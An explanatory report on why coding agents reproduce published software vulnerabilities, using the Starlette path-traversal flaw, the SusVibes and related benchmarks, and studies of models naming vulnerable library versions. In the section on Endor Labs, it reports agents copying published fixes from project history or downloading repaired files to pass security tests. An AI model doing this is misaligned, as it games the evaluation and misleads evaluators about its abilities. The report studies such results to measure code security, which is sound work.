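# Why language models reproduce software vulnerabilities that were public before they were trained

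## What does it mean to reproduce a known vulnerability?

Language models that write software are trained on very large collections of text, including public source code. Some of that code contains vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that let an outsider read, alter or break something the program should protect. Security researchers find many of these mistakes, the programmers who maintain the code fix them, and both the fix and an explanation of it become public. A model trained a few years later was probably trained on the faulty code, the explanation and the fix. Yet when someone asks the model to build the same feature, the code it writes often contains the same mistake.

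A model could reproduce a known vulnerability in at least two ways. It may copy faulty code that it stored during training, or it may write new code and make the same error as the original programmers, for much the same reasons. The two are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies. A small flaw in Starlette, a popular Python framework for building websites, shows the difference.

### The Starlette flaw

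Starlette's StaticFiles component serves images, style sheets and similar files from a folder that the site's owner chooses. Visitors are allowed to read anything in that folder and nothing outside it. A visitor can try to reach files outside the folder by putting `..` in the address, since `..` in a file path means "go up one folder". This kind of attack is called path traversal.

Starlette's programmers had seen it coming. StaticFiles works out the full path of the requested file, resolving any dots, and compares it with the path of the permitted folder. For years the comparison ran like this:

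```python
if os.path.commonprefix([full_path, directory]) != directory:
    continue   # skip the file; the visitor gets "404 Not Found"
```

Suppose the folder is `/srv/static`, and a private file called `static1.txt` lies beside it in `/srv`. A visitor requests `/static/../static1.txt`, which resolves to `/srv/static1.txt`. Here are the results for those two paths, first from the function that Starlette used and then from the one that replaced it:

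```python
>>> os.path.commonprefix(["/srv/static1.txt", "/srv/static"])
'/srv/static'
>>> os.path.commonpath(["/srv/static1.txt", "/srv/static"])
'/srv'
```

`commonprefix` compares paths one character at a time. The eleven characters of `/srv/static` are also the first eleven of `/srv/static1.txt`, so the function returns `/srv/static`. This matches the permitted folder, so StaticFiles sends the private file to the visitor. `commonpath` splits the paths at the slashes and compares whole components. Since `static` and `static1.txt` are different components, the paths share only `/srv`, and StaticFiles refuses the file. The documentation of Python's `os.path` module now includes a warning that `commonprefix` is not secure for this purpose.

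An attacker can reach only sibling files and folders whose names begin with the permitted folder's name. The flawed check still rejects the system file `/etc/passwd` because its path does not begin with `/srv/static`.

Masashi Yamane, a researcher at the security company LAC, reported the flaw to JPCERT/CC, a Japanese centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, and the centre contacted Starlette's maintainers. Programmers record changes to a codebase as commits, and the commit that removes a vulnerability is called its fix commit. Starlette's fix commit is dated 16 May 2023. The Linux distribution Debian (2026) reproduces the full commit in an update to its own Starlette package. The commit changes one word in the check, from `commonprefix` to `commonpath`, and adds a test.

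A day later the flaw had an advisory, a public notice that describes a vulnerability and lists the releases that contain it. OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, includes it as *Starlette has Path Traversal vulnerability in StaticFiles* (2023). Releases 0.13.5 to 0.26.1 have the flaw, and 0.27.0 fixes it. The entry includes a working demonstration with a file called `static1.txt` and a low severity score of 3.7 out of 10 on version 3 of the standard scale.

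The flaw also has a number, CVE-2023-29159. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public record of one specific vulnerability in one product. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a numbered class of weakness to which many CVEs belong. Starlette's flaw falls under CWE-22, the class for path traversal. Other products have their own records for the same kind of mistake. OSV's *dbt-common's commonprefix() doesn't protect against path traversal* (2026), for example, concerns a library that unpacks archive files and appeared more than three years after Starlette's fix.

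A vulnerability counts as known here if it became public before the training cutoff of the model being tested, which is the date after which the model's training data contains little or nothing. CVE-2023-29159 is known for any model with a cutoff in 2024 or later. It is a borderline case for a model with a cutoff in late May 2023, because the fix commit and the advisory were out by then, but JPCERT/CC did not publish the CVE record until 1 June, according to GCVE's *CVE-2023-29159* (2023).

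### Why the flawed version passes the ordinary tests

Programmers check their work with functional tests, small programs that confirm a feature does what its users want. Before the repair, Starlette's *test_staticfiles.py* held a couple of dozen tests for StaticFiles, which checked, for example, that it serves a file that exists, returns "404 Not Found" for one that does not, and rejects a request to post data. The flawed check passes them all because the two functions return the same result for any file inside the permitted folder.

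The suite included a test for path traversal. It creates a folder named `foo`, puts `example.txt` beside it, requests `/../example.txt` and expects a 404. The flawed check passes this test too. `foo` and `example.txt` start with different letters, so the common prefix of their paths ends before the folder's name and StaticFiles doesn't serve the file. The test would have exposed the flaw if the programmer had named the outside file `foo.txt`.

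A security test checks that an attack fails. The fix commit added one aimed at this flaw, with a folder called `static` and two private neighbours, the file `static1.txt` and the folder `static_disallow`. Starlette still runs it in release 1.0.0. The two versions of the check behave as follows:

| Request | With `commonprefix` | With `commonpath` |
|---|---|---|
| A file inside the folder | served | served |
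| `example.txt`, beside the folder `foo` | refused | refused |
| `static1.txt`, beside the folder `static` | served | refused |

Everyday use would not have shown the difference either, because browsers normally remove the two dots before sending a request. The demonstration in the advisory needs a special option in the command-line tool curl to keep them, and the new test bypasses Starlette's usual test client for the same reason.

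Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, turned this pattern into a benchmark called SusVibes, for testing coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits a codebase and runs tools over many steps; the software around the model that makes this possible, such as Claude Code, is its harness. SusVibes has 186 tasks, each of which goes back to a real fix commit. The researchers return to the code as it stood before the repair, delete the feature, and ask an agent to write it again from a description that leaves security out. They keep a task only if three things hold:

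- the codebase without the feature fails both the functional and the security tests;
- the old, vulnerable code passes the functional tests and fails the security tests;
- the repaired code passes both.

The second condition describes Starlette's situation exactly. An average task has about 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests, and most of the security tests come from the fix commits. A test written alongside one repair may reject a different repair that is just as safe, so Zhao and colleagues went through the security tests by hand and rewrote those that depended on details of the original solution. Starlette's test doesn't have this problem because it checks only for a 404. Any check that keeps the two neighbours private will pass, with or without `commonpath`.

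Results on such benchmarks are reported as three percentages. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, 60 of its solutions pass the functional tests, and 15 of those also pass the security tests. Its functional pass rate is 60% and its secure pass rate is 15%, both out of all tasks. The secure share of its working code is 15 out of 60, or 25%. It is useful to calculate this share separately because an agent can raise its secure pass rate by completing more tasks, even if the share stays the same. None of the three percentages measures security in general, since a solution can pass the test for one published flaw and contain another.

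### Three things a model can reproduce

In 2026 a coding agent rebuilt StaticFiles with its old flaw, according to *Zombie CVEs*, research that the security company Checkmarx commissioned from Ilya Kabanov. A failed security test shows that the flaw is back, but not how it got into the new code.

The agent may have output the historical code itself. Models can repeat passages of their training text nearly word for word, which researchers call memorisation. A long stretch of output that matched Starlette 0.26.1 down to its variable names and comments would be good evidence of memorisation. The check alone would not be good evidence, because it is one short line and two programmers who both use `commonprefix` will write almost the same thing independently.

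The agent may instead have written new code with the same flaw. *Deprecate confusing APIs like os.path.commonprefix()* (Larson, 2026) documents people doing both with this function. Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation, found the mistake in pip, the standard tool for installing Python packages, in a helper function that dates from 2019. In 2022 the security company Trellix proposed a nearly identical helper to projects across GitHub, in more than 61,000 pull requests (proposed changes to other people's code). Larson believes that Trellix copied it from pip. SecureDrop, a system through which whistleblowers send documents to journalists, had the same mistake, but an audit found it there in 2013, six years before pip's helper existed, so SecureDrop's programmers cannot have copied it from pip's helper. The function's name and its place in a module about paths were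 enough to mislead them. A language model that has learned what the name suggests could make the same mistake.

From here on, reproducing a vulnerability means writing code that contains the same flaw as the historical code, whether or not the text is the same.

A model can also bring back the flaw without writing any check, by listing a release that has it as a dependency, as in `starlette==0.26.1`. The site is then exposed if it uses StaticFiles and keeps something private next to the public folder under a similar name. However, 0.26.1 in a version number doesn't always mean the flaw is present. Debian 12 came with Starlette 0.26.1, and in May 2026, three years after the fix commit, its maintainers prepared a repaired package that still has 0.26.1 in its version number.

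Different checks catch these cases. A scanner that compares a project's dependencies with the advisory databases will flag the old release of Starlette. It will miss the same flaw in a newly written file server, because no advisory or CVE covers that code. Finding that flaw takes a security test or a reviewer who knows how `commonprefix` behaves.

### Three senses of knowing about a flaw

People who say that a model "knows" about a vulnerability may mean only that its training data included reports of it. This is very likely for Starlette's flaw and a 2026 model. Several databases carry the advisory, and a GitHub advisory for a different project cites Starlette's corrected check as an example to follow. Checkmarx considers it likely that current models were trained on the fixes for flaws of this kind. That is a reasonable inference from dates and wide publication. But an advisory's date cannot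 prove that it was in the training data, because developers select and filter the text they use, and outsiders cannot inspect that text for most leading models.

Reports also differ in quality. The entry at Cybersecurity Help, a vulnerability database, lists no CVE number for the Starlette flaw and incorrectly describes it as letting an attacker read arbitrary files on the system. If this entry were the only report of the flaw in a model's training data, the model would get a wrong description of the problem and no information about which function causes it.

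A stronger claim is that the model can describe or recognise the flaw when asked. Someone can test this by asking the model to explain CVE-2023-29159, or by showing it the old check and asking what is wrong. A model that understands `commonprefix` can work out the answer from the code, even if the advisory was not in its training data. Training on the advisory does not guarantee a correct answer, since a model does not retain every page it was trained on.

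Someone who wants a safe website needs the model to guard against the flaw without being asked. In this report, "security awareness" means that the model identifies the risk in a task without being prompted and writes a defence that works, including in unfamiliar code. Whether a model has been prompted is a matter of degree. Zhao and colleagues kept security out of their task descriptions, but the instructions in their main experiments still reminded agents in general terms to consider it.

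If a flaw was disclosed before a model's training cutoff, reports of it were probably in the training data. Even if they were, the model may not recognise the flaw or guard against it. Human programmers can also know about a danger and fail to prevent it. Python's documentation has noted since 2002 that `commonprefix` works a character at a time, and Larson concludes that the note was not enough. Starlette's programmers knew about path traversal and explained in a comment that their check was there to stop it. Trellix was campaigning against path traversal when it sent out a defence that was open to it. Both used a function that does not do what its name suggests.

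A correct answer can also mislead. A model that writes `commonpath` into StaticFiles may have identified the risk, or it may be repeating a fix that has been public since May 2023. The second case is fix recall, which means reproducing a published security fix from training data instead of working it out from the code. It is one form of contamination, in which a test's answers appear in the training data of the model being tested. Fix recall makes this copy of StaticFiles safe, but it doesn't show that the model would write a safe file server for a project with no published fix.

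## How often do coding agents rebuild flaws published before their training?

When researchers ask coding agents to rebuild features that once contained a published flaw, most of the working solutions contain that flaw again. In March 2026, the security company Endor Labs found the original flaw in about 90% of working solutions from Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, the figure was 57%. Both figures come from SusVibes, a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues built from real security fixes. How to interpret the figures depends on how the benchmark turns fixes into tasks and which solutions the testers count.

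### How a fix becomes a task

Zhao and colleagues started with more than 20,000 records of vulnerability fixes from two existing collections, ReposVul and MoreFixes. From the roughly 2,000 records for Python projects, they kept about 450 fixes that were for Python 3.7 or later and also changed the project's tests, because a fix without a new test gives no ready way to check for the flaw.

One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Django checks passwords slowly on purpose, to hinder guessing. If someone tries to log in with a username that doesn't exist, Django does the slow work anyway, so that the response time doesn't reveal which usernames exist. The secure version of `verify_password()` also runs a dummy check when a real account has no usable password. If it returned at once instead, an attacker could tell from the noticeably faster response that the username exists.

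A coding agent makes the task by deleting the flawed code and enough of the surrounding code to leave a coherent gap. It works on the version from before the fix so that nothing from the fix can leak into the task.

A second agent then writes a request for the missing feature in the style of a GitHub issue. The agent is told not to give implementation hints or mention security. Its requests may not always be completely neutral, since a sample in the conference slides of Zhao and colleagues begins "Add a secure repo cloning method".

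The request must also state or imply everything the repaired code does, because otherwise an agent would fail for leaving out behaviour that nobody could infer. A third agent checks this by matching each line of the repaired code to something the request states or implies. If it cannot justify a line, the process starts again with a larger gap and a new request.

The benchmark uses the tests that existed before the fix as functional tests and the tests that came with the fix as security tests, which stay hidden. Of about 420 candidate tasks, 200 had a working test environment and met the benchmark's conditions. One condition is that the code before the fix passes the functional tests and fails the security tests. Starlette is one of the projects the tasks come from.

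The agent under test receives the request and the codebase with the gap. It can run and revise its code for up to 200 steps, but it gets only one attempt at each task.

### The first results

In the first version of the SusVibes paper, from December 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-Agent, an open-source harness, completed more tasks than any other agent. Of its 200 solutions, 122 (61%) worked, and 21 (10.5%) both worked and passed the security tests, so 17% of its working solutions were secure.

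Some of the other 101 working solutions failed the security tests without having the old flaw, because those tests were too strict. Jinja, a library that fills in templates for web pages, once let attackers add extra attributes to a page by putting spaces in an attribute's name. The test for the fix expects an error with the words "Spaces are not allowed". Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a broader check that rejected the malicious name, but it failed the test because its error was worded differently. *Agent Security League*, a white paper from Endor Labs (Compagna, 2026), counts 21 tasks with overly strict tests among the 200.

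Zhao and colleagues reviewed their security tests and kept 186 tasks for the peer-reviewed version, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. In that version, Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-Agent has a functional pass rate of 57.0% and a secure pass rate of 11.8%. This means 21% of its working code is secure, so strict tests explain little of the original result. The secure pass rate averages 8.4% across all twelve combinations of four models and three harnesses.

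Comparing models only by the share of their working code that is secure can mislead. Gemini 2.5 Pro in SWE-Agent completed only 18% of the tasks, but about 35% of its working code was secure, a much higher share than Claude's. This may be partly because a weaker model completes mostly the easier tasks, which also seem easier to secure. Of Claude's working solutions, 20 of 87 were secure when the reference solution changed one file, compared with only 2 of 19 when it changed two or more.

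Zhao and colleagues also compared the models on only the tasks that all of them had completed. Gemini 2.5 Pro still came first, with 30% of its solutions secure against 18% for Claude Sonnet 4, so easier tasks cannot fully explain its lead. Gemini 3 Pro completed far more tasks overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 21% of its solutions to the shared tasks were secure.

### Kabanov's study of 2026 models

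Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, a research company, ran the original 200 tasks on four newer models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each model ran in its developer's command-line harness. Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, initiated and funded the study. According to Checkmarx's *Capability Without Security*, the page that introduces Kabanov's report, The Weather Report kept full control of the design, analysis and conclusions.

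The four models had functional pass rates of 83% to 95%. Their security results ranged from 24% to 36%, but accounts differ on what these are percentages of. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026), a news article from July, and Checkmarx's blog post both treat them as percentages of all answers. Checkmarx's page introducing the report describes them as percentages of the working code.

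The figures fit together better if 24% to 36% is the secure share of working code rather than of all tasks. Checkmarx also writes that 65% to 75% of working solutions had the old flaw. If the range refers to all tasks, a model that completed 36% of them securely, and at most 95% in any form, would have the flaw in at most 62% of its working code. The secure share of working code would then be between 25% and 43%. On either reading, more than half of each model's working solutions failed the security tests. Because Kabanov used the original set, secure solutions may have been marked as failures in up to 21 of the 200 tasks.

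The share of Claude models' working code that is secure has grown, although Checkmarx presents the results as evidence that AI-written code is becoming less safe. Checkmarx reports that the gap between the functional and secure pass rates grew from 38 to 63 percentage points for these models. The 38 points match the first SusVibes results for Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Code, which had a functional pass rate of 44% and a secure pass rate of 6%, so 14% of its working code was secure. The newer model had a gap of 63 points and a secure pass rate of at least 24%, so at least 27% of its working code was secure.

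The newer model's working code was more likely to be secure, even though the gap had grown. The gap is the number of working but insecure solutions per 100 tasks, and it matters because users are likely to accept code that works. It rose from 38 to 63 because the newer model's code works far more often.

In the first SusVibes paper, Claude Sonnet 4's secure pass rates ranged from 6% to 12.5%, depending on the harness. These earlier results contradict a report in Express Computer, an Indian technology magazine, that the secure rate "stayed flat" at 24% to 36%.

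Kabanov also ran CyberSecEval, an older benchmark that checks whether short pieces of code are secure but not whether they work. Researchers had run it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, which allows a comparison over a longer period. Lagonsin reports that security did not keep pace with coding ability but gives no CyberSecEval scores. The comparison would be weak evidence about known vulnerabilities anyway, because CyberSecEval's tasks do not involve rebuilding a feature with a documented flaw.

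### Were the flaws public before training?

Lagonsin and Express Computer both report that the models reproduced flaws published before their training. The origins of the tasks support this, since ReposVul and MoreFixes both date from 2024 and Zhao and colleagues drew on about ten years of fixes. One task comes from CVE-2018-21019, a flaw in the home-automation program Home Assistant that let anyone on the network read its error log.

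For the models Kabanov tested, even a flaw from 2024 had probably been public for some time when training ended. But Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, and developers stop collecting data some time before a release, so a few of the most recent flaws could be missing from its training data.

None of these studies has a matching set of unpublished flaws for comparison, so they cannot show whether publication before training affected the results.

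### The Endor Labs leaderboard

Endor Labs, which sells software-security tools, has run SusVibes on new models since early 2026. Its tests differ from Kabanov's in several ways. Endor prompts the agent to follow security best practices, without revealing that the task has a history. It scores only 179 tasks, leaving out the 21 that are overly strict. It also counts a solution as a failure if the agent copied the published fix from the project's history or the web, or recalled it from training.

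Compagna's white paper describes the secure pass rate inconsistently. One passage defines it as a percentage of working solutions. Another describes the best result, 17.3% for GPT-5.4 in Codex, as meaning that about nine in ten generated solutions remain vulnerable.

Endor, like Zhao and colleagues, calculates its rates as shares of all tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 112 of Endor's 179 tasks (62.6%). Its secure pass rate of 17.3% equals 31 of 179, and no whole number of solutions out of 112 gives that percentage. The other 81 of its 112 working solutions (72%) were insecure.

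The figures for Claude Opus 5 and the two Fable models come from *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, a September blog post (Compagna, 2026). The other figures come from the white paper. The last column is the secure pass rate divided by the functional pass rate.

| Model and harness | Functional pass rate | Secure pass rate | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Code | 45.3% | 6.1% | 14% |
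| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 69.8% | 10.1% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 81.0% | 8.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Cursor | 73.7% | 13.4% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 62.6% | 17.3% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5.0, Claude Code | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

From Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the functional pass rate nearly doubled while the secure share of working code fell slightly. Claude Opus 5's working code was secure about four times as often as Claude Opus 4.6's. In the spring, Compagna described security as essentially unchanged since the first SusVibes results, which was fair then but is no longer true.

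Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest secure pass rate because it completes more tasks than Claude Opus 5. Its working code is no more likely to be secure. Of its 156 working solutions, 67 (43%) passed the security tests, compared with 58 of 132 (44%) for Opus 5. The correction for copied and recalled fixes also lowered Opus 5's scores much more than Fable 5.1's.

Small differences in this table could be due to chance. Compagna ran one agent ten times on the same 20 tasks, and its secure pass rate varied between 25% and 35%. The agent solved two of the tasks securely in only 60% of the repeats, though it had originally solved both securely. Compagna recommends treating every score as uncertain by at least two to three percentage points. Fable 5.1's five-point lead over Opus 5 is not much larger than that.

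Most of the failures were more consistent. In the ten-run experiment, the code for 12 of the 20 tasks failed the security tests in every run. For 162 of the 179 tasks in the white paper, at least one of the 13 combinations of model and harness produced working code, but only 59 tasks had a secure solution from any combination. For 22 of those 59, only one combination produced a secure solution.

### Why Endor and Kabanov report different rates

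Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in both studies. Endor gives it a secure pass rate of 13.4%, while Kabanov's range for all four models starts at 24%. If Kabanov's range refers to working code, Endor's comparable figure is 18%, still below 24%.

Two of the differences in method should have lowered Kabanov's rates. Kabanov kept the 21 tasks that a secure solution can easily fail. Kabanov also added a security reminder only in a separate test, whereas Endor's standard prompt includes one.

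The harness may explain part of the gap, since Endor ran the model in Cursor and Kabanov used Google's own tool. In Zhao and colleagues' revised results, Claude Sonnet 4's secure pass rate was 11.8% in SWE-Agent but 5.9% in Claude Code.

Endor's treatment of copied fixes could have a much larger effect. The original SusVibes tasks include each project's full history, which contains the published fix. In a task from requests-kerberos, a Python library for logging in to network services, an agent recovered four missing methods from that history with just a few commands. When Endor hid the history, some agents downloaded the repaired file from GitHub instead. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) banned online retrieval through git during their own SusVibes runs because agents searched for the original fixes so often. Their team includes two of the benchmark's creators.

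Compagna measured the effect on runs submitted by others to the public SusVibes leaderboard. Gemini 3.1 Pro, running in the OpenHands harness, had a secure pass rate of 36.5%. After Compagna removed 99 solutions as copied and left out the strict tasks, the rate fell to 5.6%. The original figure overstates what the model can do, but the corrected one probably understates it, because the model might have solved some of the tasks with copied solutions without looking up the answer.

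Neither Checkmarx nor the press reports mention a similar correction in Kabanov's study. If Kabanov counted copied fixes as successes, that alone could explain the difference. Endor's rates are the better guide to what agents write without access to the published fix, though they rely on a language model's judgement about which solutions are copies.

### Results in C, C++ and other languages

SusVibes contains only Python, while *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) covers seven languages, including C and C++. The researchers work at the National University of Singapore and Alibaba. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max is one of the six models tested and also helped write the tasks, although its scores were only average.

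Of the benchmark's 150 vulnerabilities, 115 come from public CVEs. Security experts built the other 35 from flaws in their companies' own Java code, so those do not count as known vulnerabilities here. Each vulnerability appears in three tasks. In the smallest, the agent fills in missing code. In the others, it writes whole files or rebuilds a larger part of the project. The instructions never mention security, and the agents cannot access the internet or the project's history.

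The six models wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 16.4% to 25.1% (the secure pass rate). GPT-5.6 Sol completed 89.1% of the tasks and 24.7% securely, so 28% of its working code was secure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed far fewer tasks, but a similar share of its working code, 24%, was secure. Claude Fable 5 had the highest secure pass rate, but it avoided only about 12% of the vulnerabilities in all three tasks that tested them, so avoiding a flaw once did not reliably predict that a model would avoid it again.

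One of the Java tasks asks for code that imports settings from a file in YAML, a common text format. Kimi-K3 used the standard loader of a popular YAML library. That loader creates any type of object the file names, so an attacker can make it create dangerous ones. Kimi-K3 expanded its own tests from 27 checks to 33 and fixed a bug with damaged files, but its code still failed all four security tests while passing all 14 functional tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader and passed every test.

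The share of attempts that were both functional and secure varied widely by type of flaw. Across the six models, it was 34% for memory-safety flaws, such as writing past the end of a buffer, and 24% for path traversal and other file-handling flaws. It was only 2% for flaws that let an attacker make the server send requests to places it shouldn't, and less than 1% for flaws that expose private information.

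Wu and colleagues suggest that careful programmers routinely include bounds checks, but that deciding which data to withhold requires thinking about how people will use the finished program. Agents also almost never avoided information exposure in Endor's Python results.

Models wrote functional and secure code in 30% of attempts in both C and Python, and in 19% in C++, though only six of the vulnerabilities were in C++. Nearly all the C tasks concern memory safety, where the models do best, which helps to explain the C result.

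A second benchmark, SecureVibeBench, provides a rough check. It has 105 C and C++ tasks from 41 projects in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs unusual inputs to find crashes. The best agent wrote functional and secure code for 23.8% of the tasks, according to two second-hand accounts, NameOcean's news round-up *The Reality Check Week* and the blog post *SecureVibeBench and the Vibe Coding Security Gap* (2026). This is close to what Wu and colleagues found. The figure doesn't show how much of the working code was insecure, because the remaining 76.2% includes code that didn't work.

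### Why the rates do not describe everyday code

SusVibes contains only features that a human programmer once built with a security flaw, and only tasks whose functional tests don't detect that flaw. Agents therefore probably produce flawed code more often on SusVibes than they would on a random sample of coding tasks.

Checkmarx acknowledges this in its account of Kabanov's study. It describes the flawed version as the natural way to build these features, and expects a lower rate in everyday code. Wu and colleagues selected their public CVEs even more strongly, favouring vulnerabilities with large fixes in large codebases because they wanted difficult tasks.

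Other sets of tasks give very different results. In BaxBench, models build the server side of small web applications from scratch. Compagna notes that on its leaderboard in April 2026, a version of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote correct and secure code for 56.1% of the tasks without any reminder about security. Endor measured a secure pass rate of 10.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 on SusVibes. The harness and the type of work also differ, so the choice of features may explain only part of the gap.

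*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) provides an even greater contrast. It tested Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 five times on each of 48 other programming tasks, using a prompt that focused on making the code work. The functional pass rate was 94.2% and the secure pass rate was 86.7%, so 92% of the working code passed the security checks. These results can't be compared directly with the SusVibes results above, which don't include Sonnet 5.5.

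Real projects contain features like those in SusVibes, such as file servers and login systems. None of these studies estimates how much of everyday programming such features make up, so Claude Fable 5.1's 57% can't be converted into a rate for ordinary code.

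## Do models recommend library versions with published flaws?

When models give library version numbers from memory, they often name releases with published flaws. Agents that can look versions up seem to do this much less often. The main evidence for the first point is *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of ten models by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

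### How the study worked

Wang and colleagues took 1,000 questions posted from 2020 to 2025 on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Each question has an accepted answer with Python code that uses an outside library. The researchers included only libraries with at least one CVE in OSV's database, 267 in all, so the study's rates are probably higher than they would be for Python libraries in general.

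Each model answered every question in two formats. One prompt asked for a version number in a comment beside each imported library:

```python
import requests  # version==2.31.0
```

The other asked for a `requirements.txt` file, which lists the libraries a Python project needs, with a version for each. The researchers then checked every version against an index of CVEs from February 2026.

GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95% of libraries in comments but for only 6% in requirements files, where it usually wrote just the library's name. About one in ten of the versions in comments never existed. For example, several models gave version 4.8.0 of `opencv-python`, whose real version numbers have four parts.

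*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that agents gave a version for 75.0% of the libraries they added to projects on GitHub, and for 82.5% in Python. Twist and Zhang contrast this with earlier research in which chat models mentioned versions in only about 9% of conversations about libraries.

### How many of the versions had CVEs

The table shows how often each model named a version and the share of its answers that included at least one version with a CVE. An asterisk marks a cutoff that the researchers got by asking the model.

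| Model | Training cutoff | Versions named in comments | Answers with a CVE | Versions named in files | Answers with a CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Aug 2025 | 95% | 46.2% | 6% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | May 2025 | 88% | 50.5% | 15% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Jan 2025 | 91% | 50.7% | 8% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | May 2025* | 70% | 54.0% | 51% | 23.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Apr 2024* | 72% | 55.7% | 46% | 35.6% |
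| Qwen3.5-397B | Jan 2026* | 94% | 50.4% | 40% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Dec 2024* | 62% | 51.7% | 43% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | Dec 2024* | 27% | 36.7% | 59% | 44.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Jun 2024* | 91% | 52.1% | 19% | 30.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Aug 2024 | 58% | 51.7% | 8% | 21.8% |

In the comment format, 63% to 75% of the vulnerable versions had high or critical severity, compared with 29% of all OSV records for Python packages. These figures are not quite comparable, because the first counts versions and the second counts single flaws. A version with several CVEs is more likely to have at least one severe one.

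A CVE in a library does not always put programs that use the library at risk. Version 2.31.0 of requests, a library for fetching web pages, is one of the versions the models choose most often. OSV's *CVE-2024-35195* describes a flaw in it that matters only if a program turns off certificate checks for its first request to a site. The library then skips the checks for later requests to the same site, even if the program has turned them back on.

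Many of the vulnerable suggestions would also fail before they could do harm. Wang and colleagues tried to install the libraries and automatically checked whether the code matched them. Only 8% to 26% of answers in the comment format both included a vulnerable version and passed. Failures usually occurred because the versions would not install together or were too old for Python 3.12.

### Versions that the models did not choose

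When a model named no version, the researchers filled in the latest release and counted any CVE in it. This affects Qwen3-30B's results most. It named versions for only 27% of libraries in comments, so its low CVE rate there is weak evidence of which versions it chooses.

The rule also explains the most common vulnerable version in the comment format, Django 6.0.1, which appears 400 times across all ten models. Django (2026) released it on 6 January 2026, months after GPT-5.4's cutoff. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 never named a release from after its cutoff, so at least that model's entries must be fill-ins. On 3 February, Django published six security flaws and released a version that fixed them, so none of the models could have learned about those flaws in training.

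Flask, another framework for building websites, accounts for two more of the five most common vulnerable versions, 3.1.2 and 2.3.3. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2151* (2026) covers both and dates from 21 February 2026, again after every cutoff. Version 2.3.3 may also have older flaws.

The fill-ins allow one comparison. In GPT-5.4's requirements files, about 94% of the versions were the latest release, and 22% of all versions had a CVE. In comments, where GPT-5.4 chose nearly all the versions itself, 41% had a CVE. The CVE rate was therefore almost twice as high when the model chose versions from memory as when the versions were mostly the latest releases.

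### Why the models choose the same old versions

Different models tend to choose the same versions. In the comment format, 75% of the versions given for the requests library, which has more than 50 releases, were 2.31.0. For Django REST framework, a toolkit for building web services, 73% were 3.14.0. The ten most common of the 1,289 different vulnerable versions made up 26% of all the vulnerable entries.

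The versions are also old. The median release date of those that Qwen3.5-397B named was about June 2023, 31 months before its stated cutoff. For Kimi-K2.5 the median was July 2023, nine months before its cutoff, so Qwen3.5-397B's choices were no newer despite its much later cutoff.

Wang and colleagues think this reflects the amount of text about each release. A version released years before the training cutoff appears in far more documentation and requirements files than a recent one, and researchers have also had more time to find its flaws. The agreement between models from different companies fits this explanation. However, Wang and colleagues did not measure how often versions, or warnings about them, appear in training data. Three quarters of the questions also date from 2020 to 2022, and older code may need older libraries.

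### Were the CVEs public before training?

The versions in the comment format had 1,410 distinct CVEs. Wang and colleagues compared each CVE's publication date with the cutoff of each model whose answers included it. Across the ten models, the share of a model's CVEs that were public before its cutoff ranged from 72.27% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 91.37% for Qwen3.5-397B.

Some CVEs were more than twelve years old at the cutoff, and a few date from 2007 and 2008. Wang and colleagues describe these as old flaws that widely used versions still contain. Incomplete records may also explain them, since a database entry that lists no fixed release would mark every later version as vulnerable.

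The researchers conclude that the models could have avoided most of these CVEs, because the information was available during training. The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a later cutoff puts more CVEs before it even if the model's choices stay the same. For example, the flaw in requests 2.31.0 became public on 20 May 2024, so it counts as published after training for Kimi-K2.5, whose stated cutoff is April 2024, and as published before training for the other nine models.

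Training cutoffs do not explain all the differences between models. Five models have earlier cutoffs than Gemini 3.1 Pro but a higher share of CVEs published before their own cutoffs.

People have also had longer to report CVEs in old releases. If someone checks a list of 2023 releases in 2026, many of the CVEs will date from 2023 and 2024, whether a model or a person wrote the list. A high share of CVEs from before a 2025 training cutoff may therefore show only that the releases are old.

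The percentages also count each CVE once per model, however often the model chose the version that contains it. Version 41.0.3 of the cryptography library has seven CVEs, so choosing it once could add seven to a model's total, while choosing version 2.31.0 of the requests library fifty times adds no more than choosing it once. The share of CVEs from before the cutoff therefore doesn't measure what share of recommendations had a known flaw.

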